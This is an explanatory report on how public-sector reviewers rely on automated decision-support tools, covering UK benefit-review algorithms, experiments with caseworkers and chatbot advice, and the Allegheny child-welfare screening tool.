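# Automated decision support for public-sector reviewers: overreliance and skill loss

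## What do these tools do, and what is left for the reviewer?

Automated decision support is software that helps an official decide a case but leaves the decision to the official. Public bodies use it on benefit claims, visa applications, tax returns, patent applications and reports from regulated companies. Here, a *reviewer* is anyone who examines a filing and decides on it or recommends a decision, such as a caseworker, claims processor, examiner, inspector or supervisor. A *filing* is the documents an applicant or company sends in.

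When critics object that such software makes mistakes, agencies often answer that a human makes the final decision. How well this safeguard works depends on the reviewer, who can follow the software when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. After some years of using it, the reviewer may no longer be able to tell whether it is right. The law may also require the reviewer to give the affected person reasons for the decision, which could change how closely the reviewer examines the case.

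### One claim from start to finish

Dana Price, an invented claimant, is a self-employed house cleaner who rents a flat and receives Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, wants to check that her payments are right. If the DWP had every kind of decision-support tool, it would use software at six points.

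The first comes before anybody has opened her file, when claims are chosen for checking. A program can compare DWP's records with another body's and pick out the mismatches. DWP already uses automation and data matching of this sort to select claims for its reviews, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a briefing from the charity Child Poverty Action Group. Or a model trained on old cases can give each claim a *risk score*, a number or category estimating how likely the case is to involve a stated outcome. That outcome can be something other than fraud. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reported that a DWP algorithm checks messages in Universal Credit's online journal, which carries about two million a month, for words suggesting a risk of harm. Another model picks out child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down, so that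 caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* lists it among the department's useful experiments.

Suppose the software picks Dana's claim and she uploads her bank statements. An *extraction tool*, software that pulls facts out of a file or summarises it, lists her income. In March she received £640 from customers and £300 from her sister, which had the word "loan" in the reference line, but the tool lists £940 as income. A third program summarises the whole file and describes the £300 as undeclared earnings. A fourth gives the claim a high risk score, this time for the reviewer to read alongside the file. A fifth recommends cutting her payment and recovering the difference, and a sixth drafts a letter to her giving the grounds.

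Only the extraction step went badly wrong, and the later programs worked properly on what they received. The word "loan" appears only on the bank statement, so a reviewer has to open the statement to catch the mistake. Much of the work left for reviewers is going back to source documents, asking the claimant, and judging circumstances that the data doesn't include. If a reviewer starts from the draft letter, the case looks finished and there is little to do except sign the letter.

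DWP's real extraction tools are simpler than Dana's. One labels incoming post, and DWP expects staff to assess each document case by case, according to the tool's published record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. Another finds a match for the medical condition that a benefit claimant has entered. Its first version, in use from 2020 to 2024, got 35% of matches right and left agents to correct the rest, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. DWP says the updated version is 87% accurate, but Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* questions that figure because it rests on 360 cases.

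A random sample of 360 would estimate the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the sample size matters less than whether DWP drew the cases at random and whether the remaining mismatches cluster in particular conditions. The improvement also changes the agent's job. An agent who has to correct two matches in three has good reason to check them all, but may stop checking when only one in eight is wrong.

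### How many reviewers work this way

Nobody has a good count. The broadest recent survey comes from Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, who questioned 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Some 74% had used AI of some kind at work, and 68% had used generative AI, the kind that writes text. Decision-support AI, the category nearest to risk scores and recommendations, was rarer outside South Africa:

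| Group | Generative AI | Decision-support AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 25% |
| EU | 65% | 26% |
| US | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 84% | 62% |
| Social welfare and housing workers, all regions | 49% | 19% |

The paper came out in November 2026, but the answers date from March 2025. They are unweighted and come from a paid online panel. A third of the respondents worked in education, and only 188 worked in social welfare and housing. The 19% could be off in either direction. A panel of people comfortable with computers would tend to push the figures up. But the paper's printed definition of decision-support AI covers systems that support medical decisions, so a benefits caseworker who reads a fraud score every day could fairly have answered no.

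The answers on generative AI may matter more for reviewers. More than half of its users applied it to reading, reviewing and editing documents. In the EU sample, only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI, while 65% used generative AI themselves. A reviewer who pastes a file into a chatbot is using it as an extraction tool, and the employer may not know about this use or how often the chatbot leaves out a word such as "loan".

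US federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into an inventory. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The software's functions include summarisation and predictive modelling.

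This is a count of uses, so a small pilot and a tool on every claims processor's screen each count as one. It is also incomplete, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and has agencies report common commercial products only in consolidated form.

A smaller number of the uses are more closely tied to decisions about people. Agencies designated 445 uses "high-impact", which means they must test the system and offer an appeal to anyone who receives an unfavorable decision from it. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from the same data, lists an appeal process for 16. The true number may be higher, because a blank entry means that the agency did not state whether it had one.

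### Choosing the file and deciding it

Dana's claim received two risk scores, one used to select her file for review and one that the reviewer read while deciding. The same model could produce both, but their errors have different effects. If the selection score is wrongly high, Dana goes through an unnecessary review, but her payments stay the same as long as the reviewer works from the evidence. If a claim with a real error gets a low score, it isn't selected, so reviewers can't catch the error. A wrong score at the decision stage can change what Dana receives.

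The separation holds only if the reviewer does not treat a file's selection as evidence about the claim. A reviewer who knows that a model picked the file may read the £300 transfer less charitably than one who thinks it was picked at random.

DWP's longest-running fraud model scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants, and refers the high-risk ones to a caseworker. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows payment pausing while the caseworker looks. The model selects cases for review, but it does so before the decision is made, so the claimant has to wait for money. The diagram also shows the caseworker's finding going back into the algorithm. If caseworkers lean towards finding fraud in the cases they are sent, the model will be trained on findings that reflect that lean.

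The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group. DWP's analysis also indicated that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and people who were not UK nationals. A caseworker needs to know both findings to judge how much weight to give a referral.

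### What a flag means

Universal Credit's Targeted Case Reviews are the best example of what a reviewer can and cannot conclude from a flag, because DWP has published the results. The programme began in 2022 to find incorrect payments on existing claims. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reported that the government had extended it to 2031 and added similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners.

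DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that reviewers had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21%. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme, reports the same percentage. The other reviewed claims, about 79%, had no payment error. The incorrect claims include honest mistakes and cases where DWP had been underpaying the claimant, so not all of them are fraud.

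A flag of this kind is therefore only a reason to check the claim, and the reviewer will find no error in about four out of five flagged files. The check is still a burden for the claimant. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, drawing on the Lab's work, describes a 14-day limit for producing evidence that can go back years, with the benefit at risk.

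It is unclear whether 21% is a poor return. The rate fell as the programme grew, from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25, and DWP had expected 24%. DWP also found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims examined for its annual fraud and error statistics, so taken at face value, the targeting did worse than chance. The National Audit Office reports DWP's reply that the exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how much better than chance the targeting is at finding the large errors.

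None of these figures covers the machine-learning model that DWP was trialling in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that this model helps to choose claims for the same reviews and that DWP staff decide each case. The 21% covers reviews up to March 2025. In October 2025, the advances model was still the only machine-learning model DWP had deployed, and four others were in development and testing. The new model may find errors more or less often.

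Selection for review is also not a fraud referral. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October, the minister Lilian Greenwood stated that DWP does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because a reviewer who finds something suspicious in a claim that a model selected could still refer it for investigation.

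### Ways of going wrong

*Overreliance* means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, as Dana's reviewer does by signing the letter. *Underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. Anyone who knows the correct answer for each file can count both kinds of error.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants, is a possible cause of overreliance. Some studies define it more narrowly, as trusting a machine more than a human adviser. A reviewer who accepts bad advice from a tool, but would have accepted the same advice from a colleague, has overrelied on the tool without showing automation bias in this narrower sense. *Selective adherence* is following a tool's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. A caseworker who already suspects foreigners would be a poor check on a model that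 refers them too often.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person once had. Its sign is worse performance without the tool, but showing that a skill was lost requires a comparison over time, because a reviewer who does badly when the system is down may have forgotten how to read a bank statement or may never have learned.

Agencies usually have a simpler measure, the *agreement rate*, which is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the tool's recommendation. This rate alone cannot distinguish overreliance from independent judgement. Suppose 1,000 files each need a yes or a no, and the tool is right on 900. Reviewer A never *overrides* the tool, meaning that A never decides against its recommendation. Reviewer B overrides 60 of the tool's 100 errors and 50 of its correct recommendations. Reviewer C overrides 110 recommendations at random, of which about 11 are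 errors and 99 are correct.

| Reviewer | Errors accepted (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Right decisions | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 40 | 50 | 91% | 89% |
| C | about 89 | about 99 | about 81% | 89% |

B and C have the same agreement rate, yet B accepts 40 of the tool's errors and C accepts about 89. With yes-or-no files, overriding an error adds a right decision, and any other override removes one. If a reviewer makes *k* overrides and *x* of them correct errors, the number of right decisions is 900 − *k* + 2*x*. With 110 overrides, this is 790 + 2*x*, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 100, so a reviewer with an agreement rate of 89% can have an accuracy anywhere from 79% to 99%.

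The same formula shows how hard it is to improve on a good tool. Overriding the tool improves accuracy only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden files. B overrides 110 files and is right about 60, which is far better than chance, but ends up only ten files ahead of A, who read nothing.

Whether those ten files are worth B's time depends on how much harm the different mistakes do. A lets through all 100 of the tool's errors, while B lets through 40 and adds 50 new ones. If the tool's errors mostly stop money that people are owed, and B's own mistakes mostly let small overpayments continue, B does much more good than one percentage point suggests. If it is the other way round, claimants would be better off with A. To find out, an agency needs to know the right answers for at least a sample of files, which the agreement rate does not provide.

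## In experiments, do reviewers follow wrong advice?

Experimenters know the right answer to every question in advance, so they can count overreliance and underreliance separately. They usually give one group a tool's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare that group's answers with those of a group working alone. Because people working alone also make mistakes, the harm done by bad advice is only the extra errors, which can be far fewer than the total.

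In the experiment closest to benefits work, wrong advice halved accuracy. In three Dutch experiments, about nine in ten people rejected a score that conflicted with other evidence. The participants had very different information besides the advice, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Food-assistance questions with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in California for *LLMs in social services*. The caseworkers help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), the main US food-assistance scheme. Government eligibility officers decide the applications. They have more training on SNAP than the caseworkers and fewer other programmes to learn.

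Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules without looking anything up. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that agencies make, according to federal quality-control data, and two experts confirmed each answer. Caseworkers face questions close to Dana Price's case, such as how to count a cash gift from a family member when a client reports income.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had selected these suggestions beforehand from language models' answers. For each question, they picked the most helpful correct answer and, if the models had produced any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. This let them set how many wrong suggestions each person saw, from none to 21 out of 45 (equivalent to a chatbot that is 53% accurate).

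The control group got 49% right, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Caseworkers got 57% right with a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate, and 76% with one that was 96–100% accurate.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot made caseworkers less accurate, which the averages don't show. On the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the unaided control group got 38% right and caseworkers with a correct suggestion got 73%. Those with a wrong suggestion got 18.5%, 19.5 percentage points below the control group. This doesn't mean that 81.5% of them copied the chatbot, because each question had several wrong options and 62% of the control group's answers were also wrong.

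Four questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or disability. Of the questions in the experiment, these were the closest to a reviewer's job of applying a rule to a person. Unaided caseworkers got 33% of them right, and those given a wrong suggestion got 7%. Four questions is a very small sample, but the result suggests that tools may mislead reviewers when they give a general rule for a case that is an exception.

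Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). They did not agree significantly less often with inaccurate chatbots than with accurate ones. Caseworkers who had often agreed with the chatbot were more likely to agree again. The low correlation isn't very surprising, because people can judge a chatbot's answers only against what they already know, and these caseworkers knew about half the answers.

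Haste doesn't seem to explain the errors, as the median time per question was about 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. The results look much the same without the 37% of participants who failed an attention check, though inattention may have played some part. A more serious limit is that about nine-tenths of the answers given after wrong suggestions came from just 43 caseworkers, because the researchers assigned most of the others to chatbots that were almost always right.

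### How accurate must a tool be to help?

These figures are enough to work out the accuracy at which a chatbot stops helping and starts doing harm. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are correct. On the 35 questions, caseworkers get 72.9% right when the suggestion is correct and 18.5% when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 0.729*p* + 0.185(1 − *p*). They break even with the control group when

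0.729*p* + 0.185(1 − *p*) = 0.38

This simplifies to 0.544*p* = 0.195, so *p* is about 0.36. These caseworkers would be no worse off than before with a chatbot that is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

That sounds like a very low bar, and it is low because the questions were hard. Gosciak and colleagues also give the results by difficulty, and the same calculation gives very different answers:

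| Questions | Unaided | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On hard questions, unaided caseworkers did about as well as guessing, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. It therefore takes more than four correct suggestions to offset one wrong one, so the chatbot has to be right about four times in five to break even on these questions.

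Officials who know the rules well will find more of the questions easy, so a tool has to be better to be worth giving to them. An agency can't assume that a tool that helped trainees will also help experienced staff.

The calculation assumes that the two conditional accuracies, 72.9% and 18.5%, don't change with *p*. This is reasonable within the experiment, since caseworkers didn't adjust to the quality of their chatbot. The assumption may fail over months of use, because reviewers may check less as a tool improves, and each remaining error would then do more damage.

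A rough check is possible without the assumption. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores, across all 45 questions, of caseworkers who had seen chatbots of different accuracy. The line meets the unaided score of 49% at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%. This is higher than 36%, as expected for a set that includes easier questions, but it is just below the range the researchers tested.

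The 81% for easy questions is less reliable. It rests on four questions, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them. A question where the control group got lucky would count as easy, which inflates both the 75% and the break-even. But the same calculation for caseworkers who passed the attention check gives 86%. The data support only a rough estimate of about four in five.

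The harm from a tool's errors also depends on which questions it gets wrong. The language models gave fewer wrong answers to easy questions, so a chatbot with 85% accuracy overall may be more accurate than that on easy questions, where errors do the most harm. An overall percentage isn't enough for an agency, which would need the accuracy for each kind of question.

### Correct advice left unused

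Caseworkers' accuracy rose roughly in step with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate. Beyond that they fell behind, and the gap was large once the chatbot was more than 90% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when the chatbot was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but a simpler explanation that also fits is that caseworkers can't tell good suggestions from bad. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions and, on average, thought about 76% were correct. If they reject a fixed share regardless of quality, some of the rejected suggestions will be wrong when the chatbot is poor, but all will be correct when it is perfect. The plateau would then have the same cause as the harm from wrong suggestions, and raising trust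 alone would lead caseworkers to accept more wrong suggestions as well as more correct ones.

The researchers consider unused advice a much larger problem than wrong advice that is followed. Their figures support this, at least by number of errors. The real chatbot behind the experiment, built by the US company Nava, got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right. If caseworkers used a chatbot that accurate on 100 questions like the 35 above, it would be right on 85, and they would still miss about 23 of those. On the 15 it got wrong, they would miss about three that they would have got right alone. They would get about 65 of the 100 right, against 38 unaided and 85 if they simply copied the chatbot.

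That last comparison is awkward for an agency that relies on human review as a safeguard, because the caseworkers' judgement, applied on top of the chatbot, would lower accuracy by 20 points. But when the tool causes a wrong answer, the client would have been better off without the tool, which is not true of a missed improvement. The 85% is also a favourable figure, because Nava's chatbot got 76% when the researchers asked it the questions in open-ended form, as a caseworker would.

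In real use, caseworkers can also leave advice unused by never asking for it. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a related 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. The evidence on whether it eased the caseworkers' burden was inconclusive because the samples were small.

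One prompt a week may be less of a failure than it looks, since only about half of the caseworkers in the experiment said that at least once a week they met a question they couldn't answer. Caseworkers who already know the rule lose nothing by not asking, but the pilot's figures don't distinguish them from those who were wrong and didn't know it.

### A score against written evidence

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, a table showed a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups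 read that the score was 95% accurate.

The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table shows how many followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had scored lowest:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
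| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Ordinary citizens have some relevance here because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Whether advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a consultant made no detectable difference to how often they followed it. The two citizen samples combined are consistent with an algorithm effect of at most about four percentage points. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

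Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, which is right if the term means deferring more to software than to a human adviser. Participants could still have relied too much on both. If 80% had followed a wrong score under each label, the comparison would have come out the same. An agency can use the result to judge whether replacing human advisers with software would change how much people defer, but not how often they follow wrong advice.

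Few participants followed the score under either label, which is somewhat reassuring. But the percentages don't measure overreliance, because the three teachers were invented and there was no right answer about which was the worst. A participant who took the 95% at face value had a decent argument for following the score, and the large majority who rejected it may have relied on it too little.

Few people followed the score in the Dutch experiment, whereas wrong suggestions did a lot of damage in California. The most likely reason is that the Dutch participants had contrary evidence in plain words beside the number, and for just three teachers. The Californian food-assistance caseworkers had only the suggestion and their own memory of the rules. This is an inference, because the experiments differ in many other ways and neither tested this explanation. If it is right, how an agency lays out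 the screen matters a lot. Dana's reviewer would be more likely to catch an error in the summary if the bank statement were open next to it than if the statement were two clicks away.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The second Dutch experiment also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score in 8.6% of cases when the name was Dutch and in 12.3% when it was Moroccan.

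People often remember this result from the paper, but it is weaker than it sounds. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04) but not in a two-sided test (*p* = 0.08). The effect also came almost entirely from people who thought consultants had produced the score, among whom the figure rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%.

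Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably treat selective adherence as common to both kinds of advice, because the difference between the groups could be due to chance. They had also predicted that an algorithm would make the bias worse by making prejudice seem objective, and they found no sign of that. But a gap of one percentage point is very little evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

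The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They followed the score in 8.3% of cases when the teacher had a Dutch name and in 5.0% when she had a Moroccan name.

The researchers attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to select benefit applications for staff to check by hand. The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, most with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory, so human review had not protected these families. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

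When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the scandal, rather than general distrust, had put the others off algorithms. The support is modest because gaps are harder to detect in a smaller group, and it relates more to the distrust of algorithms than to the treatment of the Moroccan name.

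Other explanations are possible. The civil servants may have wanted to look fair, since they answered through a panel with links to the government, a month after a government had fallen over ethnic discrimination. Their professional training may have made them less prone to the bias, although the researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Nobody ran the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so the data can't show which explanation is right. If the researchers are right, the effect could weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

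### Professionals who knew that the tool was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who make consequential decisions at work, though not for the state (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

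A third of the professionals chose without recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

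The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override a fair recommendation to choose the applicant they wanted.

Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. This agrees with the Dutch result for citizens, where prejudice carried over into decisions made with software but the software didn't strengthen it.

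In this experiment, the generic model's advice was wrong in the sense that it was biased. It was, if anything, more accurate than the other model, at about 92% against 85% in the researchers' own testing, because gender and nationality helped to predict how applicants had performed. Professionals who wanted the higher payment therefore had a reason to follow it. The experiment shows that telling people about a bias doesn't get them to correct it when they are paid for results, but it doesn't show that they accept inaccurate output. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

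*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for the setting it studied. The paper's proposals for organisational change and clearer guidelines are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Do experts do better than paid volunteers?

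None of these participants was a serving official deciding the kind of case they handle at work. The Dutch civil servants judged schoolteachers, but worked for bodies such as ministries, municipalities and the police. The food-assistance caseworkers knew the subject but didn't make the decisions. Field studies of child-welfare scores come closer to the real job. A broader question is whether people resist bad advice better when the task is their own.

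Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of systems that give users reasons for their recommendations, drawing on fields such as medicine and education. Only 12 of the 41 papers had tested the experts for whom the system was meant. Nine studies had found automation bias and four had not. The bias appeared mostly among paid online workers, or among experts doing something unlike their job. Where experts worked on a realistic task of their own, the signs of bias were much weaker or absent. (The review's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact counts need some caution.)

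They attribute this to motivation. Someone who earns a small fee per task and will never meet the person affected has little reason to question a recommendation. If so, agency staff may be less likely to follow wrong advice, because they have more at stake. But the studies in the review differed in more than expertise. Most of those that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact and may itself lead people to rely on the tool.

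*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving both groups the same task. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 paid online volunteers judged whether a tutor's praise of a pupil was effective. The AI's advice was right on 16 of every 20 items. When it was wrong, the tutors misjudged the item about 70% of the time and the volunteers about 80%, averaged over the four versions of the screen that showed advice. (The paper's own averages, 66% and 74%, include a version with no advice.) Without advice, both groups got slightly more than half of these items wrong, so the bad advice raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for the tutors and 26 for the volunteers.

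The tutors rejected more of the bad advice than the volunteers did, but also more of the good advice. The tutors got 71% right and the volunteers 75%, and both groups would have done better by always following the AI's advice. This is the same trade-off as between Reviewers A and B earlier, except that the tutors' overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

These experts may not have had much expertise. The tutors were 22 on average, and without AI they scored 70%, no better than the volunteers' 71%. Chen and colleagues may have measured confidence rather than skill. People who think of themselves as experts override the tool more often, and whether that helps depends on whether their judgment is better than the tool's.

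The food-assistance experiment suggests that being a professional doesn't reliably protect reviewers from wrong advice. Its caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and years of experience had little to do with their scores. They said that about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and few called the material very familiar. But three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly, compared with 30% of those shown a wrong suggestion. Many of those who saw the wrong suggestion presumably knew the rule and gave it up when the chatbot contradicted them.

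## How do caseworkers use risk scores in real cases?

Much of the best evidence on how officials use risk scores in real cases comes from American child protection. In several counties, caseworkers see a score while they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They did not always follow the score. In one randomised trial, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when caseworkers could see it. In Swedish employment offices, however, caseworkers who departed from an algorithm's recommendations did worse, on average, than the algorithm would have alone.

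### How a hotline score is made

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a child to the hotline, a call worker takes the details, searches the county's records on the family and recommends whether to investigate. The worker then runs the tool, and a supervisor sees the score before making the final decision.

The first version combined two statistical models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county did. Both used the family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest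 score for any child in the report.

A family with four children therefore had eight chances of a high score. A 19 could mean that a child was in serious danger, or only that a neighbour was likely to ring the hotline again. Allegheny County later stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could be a sign of something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to its Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that the second version, which also had new data sources and a new display, came into use in December 2018.

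The tool flagged a report as a "mandatory" investigation if any child had a foster-care score of 18 or more, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

### Wrong scores on the screen

During the tool's first 17 months, some scores on workers' screens were wrong. A software fault made database queries return zeros, so an earlier report or a criminal record might not count towards the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown. Most were the same or very close, but some differed enough to matter.

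The fault created a natural experiment because it changed the score caseworkers saw without changing the family or the phone call. Researchers could not ethically show caseworkers false scores for real children on purpose.

Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which families to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the screen blindly, the two rates would have been the same. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others, so the workers had good reason to be worried.

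Workers also rejected some wrong flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The evidence on flags is much weaker than the evidence on low scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 reports with a wrong flag in their fuller analysis of the same fault, whose main title is also *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. With so few reports, the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

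We also can't tell from the gap whether wrong flags did harm. That requires comparing wrongly flagged families with similar families that had no flag, just as the Californian food-assistance experiment needed a control group that saw no suggestions. Fogliato and colleagues found that the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a wrong flag as without one (*p* = 0.02, which missed their 1% threshold). Investigations after a wrong flag also seemed less likely to lead to services. Workers may well have overrelied on wrong flags even if they followed them less often than correct ones.

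The fault also didn't affect scores at random. A wrong zero changes nothing for a family with no record, so the scores that were too low probably belonged mostly to families with a history. A worker who read that history in the county's system had reason to investigate whatever the score. Workers who ignored the score would therefore have produced the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. But they didn't ignore the score completely. Of the reports that met the test for a flag, staff investigated 58% before the county had the tool and 71% afterwards.

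The data also can't show how many children needed services when workers decided not to investigate, because the county finds out whether a family needs services only by investigating.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still open the family's records, which were correct, and that many workers had learned the job without a score. The first point fits the Dutch school-board experiments, where most people rejected a score when they saw evidence against it.

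### Racial gaps with and without the caseworkers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that if the tool had decided alone in Allegheny County, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When staff made the decisions with the tool, the gap was 9 points.

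This is easy to read as proof that workers corrected a biased tool, but a gap can shrink without any good judgement. Suppose the tool would investigate a share *r* of a group, and a worker reverses a fraction *f* of its recommendations at random. The share investigated becomes

*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*f* = *r*(1 − 2*f*) + *f*

If a worker reverses a random fraction *f* of the recommendations, the gap between two groups shrinks to 1 − 2*f* times its original size. Narrowing it from 20 points to 9 requires an *f* of 0.275. A worker who reversed a little over a quarter of the recommendations at random would have narrowed the gap just as much, but would have made many more mistakes.

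Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed the workers, who weighed everything in the report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations, so their decisions were clearly not random. The tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but the workers were trying to achieve something else.

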